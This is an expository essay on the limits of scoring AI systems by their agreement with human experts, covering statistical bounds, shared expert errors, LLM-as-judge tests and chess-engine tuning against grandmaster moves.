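# Measuring Systems Meant to Surpass Experts by Their Agreement with Experts

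## What agreement with experts measures and what it misses

Developers score many AI systems by how often they agree with human experts, even though the systems are meant to outperform those experts. A program that reads medical scans gets a point for each scan on which it gives the radiologist's diagnosis, and a chess program may get one for each position in which it picks the move a grandmaster played. If the system is right where the expert was wrong, it gets no point, and a system can't outperform its experts without sometimes missing points this way.

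*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) traces the hope of outperforming the experts who supply the answers back to Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared experts' informal predictions with those of simple linear formulas. *Who Said What* (2017) states that neural networks that classify images should do much better than the experts who label their training images. Those experts left much room for improvement. Two of them gave the same image the same label 55.4% of the time, and a single expert who saw an image again later repeated the earlier label 70.7% of the time.

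Evaluators rely on experts anyway because the *true answer*, meaning what is correct whether or not anyone has observed it, tends to be unseen, late or expensive to get. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give the usual examples. A biopsy, surgery or years of follow-up eventually confirm a radiologist's reading, a forecast can be checked only after the event, and a suspicion of fraud only after an investigation. They advise scoring against such answers wherever they are available, even if only for a subset of cases. Most evaluations use weaker answers. The *reference standard*, the set of answers an evaluator scores a system against, may therefore contain errors, and in medicine it usually does. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, note that true gold standards are rare there.

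Sometimes the errors are large. Studies of AI systems that detect apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, often use a reference label agreed on by experts who read the same image as the system. The review *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* cites a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against examination of the tissue, meaning it caught about a quarter of the disease present. A study can follow every reporting guideline in the field and still use this kind of reference, because the guidelines cover how the experts made the label but not whether they made it independently of the image under test. The system's correct diagnosis can then count as an error, and *Addressing the need for economic modelling* warns that the mistake carries over into estimates of what a test is worth.

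### An expert who is right 85% of the time

In a simple example, an expert answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 85% of cases. A *policy* is a rule, learned or written, that picks an action, such as a move, a diagnosis or a dose, in each situation. In this example, it picks yes or no. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the policy gives the same answer as the expert.

If an expert is right 85% of the time, a perfect policy scores only 85% on agreement, because it agrees with the expert exactly when the expert is right. A policy that copies the expert, mistakes included, scores 100%.

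If a system is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the expert's, both are right in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases. Both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, and they agree there too because only one wrong answer is possible. Their agreement rate is therefore 78%.

If the copy flips 22% of its answers at random, it also agrees with the expert 78% of the time. It is right when it keeps a right answer (0.78 × 0.85 = 66.3%) or flips a wrong one (0.22 × 0.15 = 3.3%), for a total of 69.6%. The two systems have the same agreement score, but their accuracy differs by about 20 points.

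A system that scores 78% against this expert could have any accuracy from 63%, if it repeats all the expert's mistakes, to 93%, if it repeats none of them. Resnick and colleagues make the same point with labels that are 90% right. A perfect classifier scores 90% against them, but so can a classifier that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats all the labels' mistakes. Knowing how often the experts err does not help much without also knowing how often the system makes the same mistakes.

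Omurtag and Fenton derive a correction for imperfect references by assuming that, given the patient's true state, the test and the reference err independently. They tried it on EEG recordings (traces of the brain's electrical activity) from emergency patients in Brooklyn, treating readings made with the patient's full record as the reference and blinded readings as the test. If the reference was perfect, the blinded readings had a specificity of 0.64, meaning that they correctly identified 64% of normal recordings as normal. If the reference was right on only 90% of abnormal recordings and 98% of normal ones, the same data gave a specificity of 0.81. Resnick and colleagues think the independence assumption is generally unsafe, since software may rely on different features from people or process them differently. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* proves that weaker assumptions still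 yield bounds on accuracy from expert labels alone.

Asking more experts helps less reliably than one would expect. Resnick and colleagues construct two classifiers with true accuracies of 74% and 64%. When scored against the majority vote of three raters, the better classifier gets 63.1% and the worse one 63.3%. Much of the better classifier's advantage comes from cases where a single rater is right only 54% of the time and a majority vote of three is still close to chance.

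### Kappa and the Elo scale

Researchers often report *Cohen's kappa* in place of the raw agreement rate. It discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater answered at random while keeping their own overall share of yes and no answers. Suppose the expert and both 78% systems each say yes half the time. Then p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.78 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.56 for both the good system and the spoiled copy. The perfect system gets 0.70 and the exact copy of the expert gets 1, because kappa corrects for chance agreement but still measures agreement with the expert.

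The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that agreement does not mean correctness, whichever measure is used, kappa included. Agreement will be poor if a new test is better than the one it is compared with, but also if the new test is bad and the old one fairly good. No statistical method can tell these two situations apart from the agreement data. The measures also shift with the mix of patients. In one worked example, quadrupling the number of healthy subjects lowers the share of the old test's positives that the new test confirms from 90.9% to 76.8%, even though neither test has changed.

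Games permit a score that leaves experts' choices out altogether. An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, computed from results, and the gap between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points predicts 76%. A player who beats these predictions gains points. Elo doesn't penalize a program for a move no grandmaster would choose if the program goes on to win. But the ratings compare players only within the pool where they played, and they measure how well someone plays without identifying which moves were good.

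### Who is right when they disagree

Most fields have no final score to consult. There is still a simple way to see what an evaluator would need to know.

Let d be the share of cases in which system and expert disagree, and w the share of those disagreements in which the system is right. In a yes-or-no task exactly one of them is right whenever they differ. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together; call the share of all cases in which they agree and are right r. The system's accuracy is then r + dw, and the expert's is r + d(1 − w). Subtract, and r drops out:

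system's accuracy − expert's accuracy = d(2w − 1)

For the system that is right 90% of the time, d is 0.22. The system is right and the expert is wrong in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of all cases, so w = 0.135/0.22 ≈ 0.61. The formula then gives a lead of 5 points (90% against 85%). The spoiled copy also has d = 0.22, but a random flip gives the right answer only when the expert was wrong, so w = 0.15 and the formula gives −15.4 points (69.6% against 85%).

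| System | Agreement rate | d | w | d(2w − 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85% | 0.15 | 1 | +15 points | 100% |
| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 78% | 0.22 | 0.61 | +5 points | 90% |
| Exact copy of the expert | 100% | 0 | none | 0 | 85% |
| Copy with 22% of answers flipped | 78% | 0.22 | 0.15 | −15.4 points | 69.6% |

The agreement rate is 1 − d. It contains one of the two numbers that matter and leaves out w.

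A table in the FDA guidance provides a check on the identity. In it, 220 subjects take a new test and an older one, and a third method establishes who has the condition. The tests disagree on 9 subjects, and the new test is right on 8 of them. The gap in accuracy should therefore be 9/220 × (16/9 − 1) = 7/220, or 3.2 points, and a direct count confirms it, with the new test right on 212 subjects and the older one on 205. The disputed cases determine this gap but not the accuracy of either test. Both tests were wrong on 7 other subjects, and the gap would have been the same if that number had been 50. The guidance says that settling the disputes shows which test is right more often but not by how much. That is true for sensitivity and specificity, and for the ratio of the two accuracies. It is too strict for the difference in accuracy among the subjects studied, which is 7 in 220 whatever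 happened in the agreed cases. An evaluator who wants only that difference can save money by checking only the disputed answers.

The cancellation works for accuracy but not for some other scores. In *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) examine F1, a common score for finding rare positives. F1 is twice the number of correct positive calls, divided by the sum of actual positives and positive calls. In their example, two classifiers disagree on three items out of ten. The bold one calls all three positive and the cautious one calls all three negative. Only one is actually positive, so the cautious classifier is ahead by one item on accuracy, whatever the labels of the other seven. The classifiers agree on those seven, calling three positive and four negative. If four of the ten items are actually positive, three of those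 positives are among the agreed items. If both classifiers called those three negative, the bold classifier's F1 is 0.20 and the cautious one's is 0. If both called them positive, the order reverses, with scores of 0.80 for the bold classifier and 0.86 for the cautious one.

With more than two possible answers, the system and the expert can disagree and both be wrong. If v is the share of disagreements in which the expert is right, the gap becomes d(w − v), so the system can be more accurate than the expert even when w is below one half. For example, if they disagree in 30% of cases, and in those cases the system is right 40% of the time, the expert 30% and neither 30%, the system is 3 percentage points ahead. The yes-or-no formula would put it 6 points behind.

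All of this assumes that someone can establish who was right. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), which compares automated ways of classifying material from software projects, sorts disagreements with its reference labels into four kinds: the label was wrong, the systems were wrong, the task definition allowed both answers, or nobody had enough information to tell. The last two kinds have no winner, so an evaluator who picks one is measuring their own preferences.

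### Two requirements for a better measure

A *justified disagreement* is a case where the system and the expert differ and the system is right. An *arbitrary deviation* is an answer that differs from the expert's but is no more likely to be right. A measure for systems that may surpass experts has to give credit for justified disagreements and none for arbitrary deviations.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The agreement rate gives no credit for arbitrary deviation because it gives no credit for any deviation. A score for originality would credit every justified disagreement, but it would rate the spoiled copy as highly as the system that is right 90% of the time.

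Counting only the expert errors that a system corrects also fails as a measure, because it ignores the right answers that the system spoils. The spoiled copy corrects the expert in 3.3% of cases by luck, but it spoils a right answer in 18.7%. Only a measure that subtracts those losses shows that the flips make the copy worse than the expert. The better system corrects 13.5% and spoils 8.5%. Its lead comes from the difference between the two figures, so a few striking cases in which a machine was right and the doctors were wrong can't establish that the machine is better.

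### When agreement is still a sound score

Agreement is still useful while a system is well below expert level, because most of its disagreements are then its own mistakes. If an expert is right in 85% of cases and a system agrees with the expert in fewer than 70%, the two differ in more than 30% of cases. The expert is wrong in only 15%, so the system is right in fewer than half of the disputes and must be less accurate than the expert overall.

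Agreement can also rank stronger systems correctly, provided that their errors are independent of the expert's. In the running example, the agreement rate is then 0.15 + 0.70 × accuracy, which rises with accuracy to 85% for a perfect system. Consistent with this, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations of medical tests that an imperfect reference did limited harm to estimates of the difference between two tests in sensitivity or specificity, except where one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. That exception is what one would expect when comparing a system trained to imitate experts with one that learned some other way.

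Sometimes the goal is also to imitate the expert. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives the example of an investment firm that wants a model to interpret news as its own economist does, so the economist's answer is the right one, odd habits included. Similarly, LIBOR, the former benchmark interest rate, was an average of estimates that banks submitted, so a forecaster had to predict that average, whatever the true cost of borrowing. Problems arise when people take agreement as evidence of more than successful imitation. Kucharski discusses a collection of Reddit comments that annotators tagged with emotions. A tag entered the consensus if at least two people chose it, so one comment was tagged "approval" although three of its five annotators had not picked that tag. A language model trained on the consensus matched it better than 87% of the human annotators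 did. Kucharski argues that the model had at best learned the rule for combining the tags, which falls far short of understanding emotion better than people do.

Finally, the experts' verdict may define the right answer, as it does when people judge whether a joke is funny. For such tasks, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the system against each rater separately and averaging the scores. If 60% of people would call a comment offensive, a system that calls it offensive would score about 60% by this method, but close to 100% against the majority vote of a very large panel.

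They find no sound way to score a system against human labels when the task has an objective answer, nobody knows that answer for the test cases, and a mistake does the same harm whether the case was obvious or borderline. They consider this combination uncommon, but it is probably much more common among systems meant to surpass experts. Claiming that a system has surpassed experts assumes there is an objective answer, and a missed tumor harms the patient just as much if most radiologists would have missed it too.

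## Proving from expert labels alone that a system beats the experts

When nobody knows the true answers for a test set, an evaluator can still count how often the experts who labeled it agree with one another and with the system. The 2023 version of *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* shows that these counts are sometimes enough to prove that the system is more accurate than the average expert. The proof sets an upper bound on the average expert's accuracy and a lower bound on the system's. If the system's lower bound is above the experts' upper bound, the system is better. Each bound requires an assumption, and the one behind the lower bound is doubtful for systems trained on the same experts' labels.

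### The ceiling and the floor

If a question has one correct answer, two annotators who are both right must agree. They therefore agree at least as often as they are both right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* assumes that annotators are positively correlated, meaning that one is at least as likely to be right when another is right as in general. This is usually plausible, because a question that is easy for one person tends to be easy for the next. If a_i and a_j are the accuracies of annotators i and j, then

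P(i and j agree) ≥ P(both right) ≥ a_i × a_j

Averaged over all pairs, with each annotator also paired with themselves, the right-hand side becomes the square of the average accuracy. Hence

average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(average pairwise agreement)

If two experts are each right on 85% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them. The ceiling on their accuracy is then √0.745, or 86.3%, just above the true 85%.

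Annotators always agree with themselves, which inflates the ceiling when the panel is small. The paper therefore also reports a tighter ceiling that excludes this self-agreement. The two ceilings converge as the panel grows, but the tighter one can be slightly too low if the members of a fixed panel differ in skill.

The floor comes from the system's agreement with a pooled label, such as the annotators' majority vote. System and pool agree either because both are right or because both make the same mistake. The paper assumes that when the pooled label is wrong, the system gives the true answer at least as often as it repeats the pool's mistake. It follows that

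P(system and pool agree) = P(both right) + P(same mistake) ≤ P(both right) + P(only the system right) = system's accuracy

Under this assumption the ordinary benchmark score is an underestimate. The paper calls the assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it.

The method can easily miss a system that is better than the experts. Suppose we compare the system that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, to the majority vote of three of these experts, who are each right 85% of the time. The vote is right in 93.9% of cases, and the system agrees with it in 85.1%, which is below the ceiling of 86.3%. With eleven experts, the vote is right in 99.7% of cases and the system agrees with it in 89.8%, so the system passes.

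### Tests on images, sentiment and inference

The paper checked the bounds on two tasks with known answers. Annotators hired online looked at computer-generated images of 20 to 40 objects and picked the most common of three colors or the most common of five shapes. Each task had 100 images and ten annotators per image. The average annotator was right 83.6% of the time on color and 54.2% on shape. Two object-detection models, one trained on 512 generated images and the other on 128, answered by detecting and counting the objects.

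The floors stayed below the models' true accuracy, and the ceilings stayed above the annotators' true accuracy. The stronger model's floor exceeded both versions of the ceiling when there were more than four annotators on color and more than six on shape. The weaker model was only marginally better than people on color, and its floor was so close to the ceiling that the method couldn't clearly distinguish the two.

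Both assumptions held. An annotator's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.0% on color, and from 54.2% to 58.6% on shape, when another annotator was right. When the pooled color label was wrong, both models were always right. When the pooled shape label was wrong, the weaker model was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. Those percentages match 11 and 17 images out of 19, so the shape check probably used very few cases. It was also easy to pass, because models that learn to detect shapes in generated images cannot pick up the annotators' habits.

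The paper then examined published results on language tasks, where the true answers are unknown. In sentence inference, a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In sentiment classification, it rates how positive or negative a text is.

| Task | Annotators per item | Ceiling without self-pairs | Ceiling with self-pairs | Best listed model's floor |
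|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, three classes | 5 | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.919 |
| Sentiment, two classes | 3 | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Sentiment, five classes | 3 | 0.660 | 0.790 | 0.591 |

The best inference model scored 0.919, beating even the looser ceiling of 0.879. To allow for sampling error, the paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average over N items is off by more than t in a given direction at exp(−2Nt²). The paper allows half of the 0.04 gap, or 0.02, for error in the annotators' agreement rate. With 10,000 items in the inference test, the probability of an error that large is at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The remaining risk is far smaller, so the confidence is 0.9997. The two-class sentiment test had only 1,821 items, and the confidence for its best model was 0.47 or 0.62, depending on how one divides the allowance.

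No model passed on five-class sentiment, but that doesn't mean the models were worse than people. The floor on even a perfect system's accuracy can't exceed the accuracy of the pooled labels. Two annotators agreed on only about 44% of these items (0.660²), so a label pooled from three such annotators may well be wrong too often for any system to pass.

The confidence scores account only for sampling error and are calculated as if both assumptions hold. The paper recommends collecting some true answers to check the assumptions, and warns that they may fail if annotators collude. The positive-correlation assumption could also fail for a panel of narrow specialists. If two people each get half the questions right, but never the same ones, they never agree, and the ceiling is zero even though each has an accuracy of 50%.

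### Independent and shared errors

The larger risk is in the floor. A *shared error* is a mistake that many experts make in the same direction, so pooling their answers does not remove it. Voting works well against scattered errors. If eleven independent experts are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right 99.7% of the time. But if a question is misleading and each expert has only a 40% chance of getting it right, adding experts makes the pooled answer worse. A majority of three is then right 35% of the time, and a majority of eleven 25%.

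A system trained on the annotators' labels can learn those mistakes and then pass without being better than the annotators. Suppose 80% of yes-or-no questions are ordinary, with each annotator right 95% of the time, and 20% are misleading, with each annotator right 40% of the time. The annotators err independently within each group.

- The average annotator is right in 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 84% of cases.
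- Two annotators agree in 0.80 × 0.905 + 0.20 × 0.52 = 82.8% of cases, so the ceiling is √0.828 = 91%.
- The majority of a very large panel is right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. A system that always predicts this majority has a floor of 100%.

The system passes by nine points, but its accuracy is 80%, four points below the average annotator's. The positive-correlation assumption holds here, but the assumption behind the floor fails because the system repeats all the pool's mistakes. No one could detect this from the annotators' labels.

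A system that learns from experts can also become better than they are. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg found that a model trained to mimic experts' predictions could be more accurate than the experts on new cases. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* cites this result as one of its forerunners. The usual explanation is that people apply their own rule inconsistently, while a model fitted to their judgments reproduces the rule without most of the inconsistency.

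Edwin Zhang and colleagues found something similar in chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained models on games by players below a fixed rating, then had the models play the move they assigned the highest probability almost every time, instead of sampling moves in proportion to how often people play them. This works much like a majority vote among the players. Weak players often make different blunders, so the vote filters many of them out. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 played at around 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them in the same way, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its training games.

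Both results concern errors that differ from person to person. If all the weak players misjudge a position in the same way, their most popular move is still wrong. A system that imitates experts can outperform the typical expert and still make the mistakes experts share.

### Measuring how much experts share

In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts' departures from a numerical score were independent. Ten researchers compared the same 200 pairs of crystals and chose the one in each pair with the flatter electronic band, a feature that can point to unusual magnetism or superconductivity. A formula also scored the pairs. "Error" here means disagreement with the formula, which is not ground truth.

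If two experts depart from the formula independently at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other at a rate of e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁). If both rates are 20%, the experts should disagree 32% of the time. The observed disagreement was lower than predicted for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts.

This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because hard comparisons could also produce it. If all the experts are close to guessing on the same few items, their departures will be concentrated there even if nobody leans in a particular direction. Okabe and colleagues simulated experts who found some comparisons hard but had no common lean, and a count of 44 out of 45 pairs still occurred in 4–9% of the simulations. The size of the gap between predicted and actual disagreement is better evidence. Among comparisons of similar measured difficulty, real experts disagreed 7.5 percentage points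 less often than predicted. The simulated gap averaged 3.6 points and never reached 7.5 in 400 runs.

The study attributes the pattern to a criterion that the experts share and the formula lacks, and the experts may well be right. They favor two known materials that have partly flat bands and that the formula would discard. But the statistics would look the same if the experts shared a mistake.

A vision-language model, GPT-5.4, judged the same pairs without information about the formula. The expert majority and the formula disagreed on 27 comparisons, and the model's choice matched the experts' on 25 of them. If the formula were correct, the model would have repeated 25 of the majority's 27 mistakes, badly violating the assumption that even random guessing satisfies. So a model may share experts' leanings even if it wasn't trained on those experts' votes.

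### Other tests that rely on agreement

An older method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates a separate table of error rates for each annotator. It starts from a guess at the true answers, computes how often each annotator departs from them, re-estimates the answers by giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This can be more accurate than a simple vote when annotators differ in skill. Its standard form assumes that annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed. If most of them share an error, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy and lowers that of the annotators who were right.

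The discrepancy ratio, which Lovchinsky and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares how far a model's answers are from those of expert annotators with how far the annotators' answers are from one another's. They used it to conclude that their medical-imaging models outperformed even the best experts in their data. But the ratio shows only that a model is closer to the experts than they are to each other, which is not enough to support that conclusion.

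A large language model that judges other systems' answers can easily reach that position. In the example with misleading questions, the system that copies the majority is less accurate than the annotators, but it agrees with each of them in 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 88% of cases, while two annotators agree in only 82.8%. This happens because two annotators differ by the noise of both, while a system at the center of the group differs from each annotator only by that annotator's noise.

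*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) reports that its AI judge's average kappa with three biomedical experts was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between two experts. The paper describes this as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it".

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned such comparisons into a formal test. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares, item by item, how well the model and that person match the remaining annotators. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper than a human annotator, and it passes if it significantly beats at least half of the annotators. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting.

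Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with discrete answers, the optimal judge under their measure always predicts the annotators' majority vote. That suits a researcher who wants to replace one annotator and has no better standard than the group's view. It also means that a system can't improve its score by being right when the majority is wrong.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that works when different people label different items. It replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a set margin. The researchers describe bias shared by humans and the model as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations, although in their simulation of such bias the test still passed worse models less than 5% of the time. They also compared the test's results with independent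 labels on one image dataset. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. However, the annotators in that dataset were right 94% of the time, so there were few errors that a model could share.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, propose reporting scores separately by how much the experts agreed on each item. If each expert has a 60% chance of matching the majority, even a good doctor has almost no chance of scoring 80 out of 100, and a coin-flipper doesn't score much worse. If that chance is 90%, the doctor almost always reaches 80. The paper recommends this split whenever the overall score is below 80%.

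Separating images by how many radiologists agreed makes a large difference on chest X-rays. For an enlarged heart, Google's Gemini 3 nearly matched radiologists overall, with an F1 of 0.66 against their 0.68, but it was 35 points behind on the images where all five reference radiologists agreed. For medical devices visible in the image, radiologists' F1 fell from 0.98 under full agreement to 0.72 when only three of the five agreed, while the models stayed near 0.76 and overtook them.

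Stratified scoring therefore works well for detecting a system that is worse than experts, but it can't show that a system is better. On unanimous items, a system can at most match the panel. The majority label is least reliable on divided items, where a better system would have the most to add. *Adjudication*, in which experts settle a disputed case by discussion or further review instead of by vote, may improve those labels, but it doesn't re-examine cases that nobody disputed.

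### When experts can only rule an answer out

All these methods ask experts for the right answer, but Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, ask them only to rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. On multiple-choice questions, such labels are enough to estimate a system's accuracy, even if nobody knows the right answers.

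Suppose each question comes with one option that a specialist has ruled out, drawn uniformly from the K − 1 wrong ones. A system with accuracy A is wrong in a share 1 − A of cases. Whenever it is wrong, its choice is one of the K − 1 wrong options, so it has a 1/(K − 1) chance of having picked the one that the specialist ruled out. If m is the rate at which the system picks the ruled-out option, then m = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and therefore

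A = 1 − (K − 1) × m

If a system choosing among five options picks the ruled-out option 4% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.04 = 84%. It gets full credit for a right answer that no expert could have given.

The draw must be uniform, because if specialists ruled out only absurd options, a poor system would never pick one and would seem perfect. Yin and colleagues ensure this by picking one of the K options at random and asking the specialist responsible for it whether it is the answer. Each wrong option is therefore equally likely to be asked about, and a "no" rules it out. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, which they set aside and can combine with the estimate later.

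The estimate needs more data because a ruled-out option carries less information than an answer. Matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out ones, about 4.6 times as many in the example. In a test on medical exam questions with equal numbers of both kinds of label, the estimate from ruled-out labels was 92.67%, against 92.66% from the full answer key. On a broader exam benchmark, the average was also close, at 77.0% against 78.0%, but the standard deviation across three runs was 12.5 points.

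In these experiments Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from known answers. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test how reliably real specialists reject options, and the formula magnifies their mistakes. Suppose that, with five options, specialists wrongly reject the true answer in 10% of the cases where they are asked about it. A perfect system would then pick the ruled-out option about 2.4% of the time, and its estimated accuracy would be only 90%. A system that has learned to avoid the same true answers that specialists wrongly reject would not be marked down for them, so shared errors can distort this measure too. The method also needs a fixed list of options and a specialist who can judge each one, and many open-ended problems have neither.

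## Chess: tuning engines to choose the grandmaster's move

Programmers can score a chess program by how often it picks the move a grandmaster played, or by how many points it earns in games. They can then compare the scores to test whether a program that agrees more with experts also plays better. Tuning for agreement often made weak programs much stronger, but the settings that agreed most with experts weren't always the ones that played best.

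### Deep Thought and the 868 games

A team at Carnegie Mellon University built the chess computer Deep Thought in the late 1980s. It was the forerunner of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Thought looked several moves ahead and rated the positions it reached with an *evaluation function*, a weighted sum of features:

E(P) = A₁ × F₁(P) + A₂ × F₂(P) + …

Each F measures one feature of the position P, such as the difference in pawns or how close the king is to the center, and each A is the weight of that feature. Deep Thought had roughly 100 weights. In the spring of 1988, team member Andreas Nowatzyk wrote a program that fitted them to 868 grandmaster games.

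If someone could supply the true value O(P) of every position, the standard method would be *least squares*. It picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors, (O(P) − E(P))². Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives one linear equation per weight, and a computer can solve them together. But nobody had the true values. The team instead assumed that the winner of each game had chosen better moves than the alternatives, and worked as follows:

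1. Take each position in which the eventual winner was to move, leaving out the first few moves of the game.
2. For every legal move, search three plies ahead (a *ply* is one move by one player) and score the result with the current weights.
3. Set a target for each move. The target for the winner's move is its score plus a small amount f, and the target for each of the n alternatives is its score minus f/n. With 19 alternatives and f = 19, the winner's move goes up by 19 and the others go down by 1 each. The total doesn't change, which keeps the scores from inflating.
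4. Use least squares to find the weights that come closest to these targets across all positions.
5. Repeat with the new weights.

An early version of the tuning procedure ran until the number of positions in which the program preferred the winner's move stopped rising. This increased agreement but did little for the program's play. Later versions made the size of each adjustment depend on how badly the program had misjudged the move, and these did somewhat better in tournaments that the program played against itself. But they also drew the scores of good and bad moves closer together, and the program's play became more erratic even as it matched more grandmaster moves. The number of matches doesn't show this, because it depends only on which move the program ranks first. The team added a correction to keep the scores spread out.

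Nowatzyk found that the best settings usually came after 10 to 15 iterations, while agreement with the grandmasters typically peaked after 20 to 30. Choosing the settings with the highest agreement would therefore have meant choosing weaker ones. He gave these figures from memory twelve years later, without match scores, so the difference in playing strength is unknown. He also thought 868 games were too few to tune so many weights, so the later iterations may have been fitting quirks of those games.

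Anantharaman (1997), another member of the team, had more success tuning a software version of Deep Thought to agree with the moves of human masters, and tested different settings in 500-game matches against a fixed opponent. Tuning from scratch took about a week and achieved 98% of the evaluation function's performance. Tuning from the best weights found so far added 34 rating points. That lead corresponds to an expected score of about 55%, which is close to the smallest advantage detectable in a 500-game match. The two findings are compatible, since tuning toward agreement can improve a program even if the settings that agree most with human masters aren't the strongest.

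Disagreement with experts can also expose a real weakness. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland describe in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance* how Gerald Tesauro used a database of expert positions to show that Deep Blue gave too little weight to king safety in 1996. The team raised those weights before the 1997 match with Kasparov, and later analysis showed that the change mattered. They also cite earlier work by Marsland, who found that tuning a program until it ranked the recommended move fairly high was helpful, but insisting that it rank that move first was counterproductive. That makes sense if the expert's move is usually good but often not the only good one.

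### Agreeing about positions

*Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and Buro, 2004) measures agreement differently, by how closely the open-source program Crafty matches human annotators in ordering positions. The 649,698 positions come from *Chess Informant*, a series of books in which strong players annotate important games and mark positions with one of seven symbols, from "Black is winning" to "White is winning".

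Their measure was *Kendall's tau*, which compares every pair of positions. A pair is concordant if the program and the annotators agree on which position is better for White, and discordant if they disagree:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a program and an annotator rank three positions and differ only on the order of the last two. They agree on the order of two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 1/3. Tau ranges from −1 to 1, but ties keep it from reaching either end, and with only seven symbols there are many ties.

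Tau rose from 0.21 when Crafty searched one ply ahead to 0.58 at seven plies, and the longer version of the study reports 0.64 at ten. Programs also play better when they search deeper, so the researchers took the rise as evidence that tau measures decision quality. They expected tau to rise more slowly at greater depths, partly because the human assessments become less accurate relative to the program's.

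They then used tau to tune 11 of Crafty's weights. In each iteration, the tuning program moved each weight slightly up and down, measured tau on a sample of 32,768 positions, and adjusted the weight in the direction that raised tau. In the first run, all the weights started at an arbitrary 50, far too low for a bishop or knight, which Crafty normally values at 300. The tuned program played the original, hand-tuned Crafty from two sets of starting positions.

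| Iteration | Score over 60 games | Score over 400 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 40.8% | 35.0% |
| 300 | 56.7% | 51.0% |
| 400 | 55.0% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 51.7% | 44.6% |
| 600 | 49.2% | 49.5% |

Tuning the weakened program only to agree with human judgments clearly improved its play, returning it to the level its author had reached through years of hand-tuning. The decline after iteration 300 resembles what the Deep Thought team saw, but it may be chance. The standard error of a 60-game score is about 5 percentage points, so a drop of 7.5 points between two such matches is not unusual. If we pool both sets of games, the score fell only from 51.7% at iteration 300 to 49.5% at iteration 600.

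The second run gives stronger evidence. It started from Crafty's default weights, and tau rose from 0.42 to 0.51 over 150 iterations. The tuned program scored 52.5% against the original at iteration 50, but only 34.2% at iteration 125 and 42.5% at iteration 150. Its combined score in the last two matches was 38%, nearly four standard errors below an even result.

Ranking the three sets of weights by tau alone would have put them in the wrong order. The second run's final weights had the highest tau, at 0.51, followed by the defaults at 0.42 and the first run's final weights at 0.39. In matches, the first run's final weights were about as good as the defaults, and the second run's were worse.

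### Why higher agreement came with worse play

Two interacting weights caused much of the drop in playing strength. One scales king safety in general, and the other controls how differently the program treats its own king and its opponent's. Tuning pushed the first from 100 to 362 and the second from −40 to −132, so the program gave a lot of weight to its own king's safety and little or none to its opponent's. When the researchers held these two weights fixed and tuned the other nine, the tuned program played about as well as the original.

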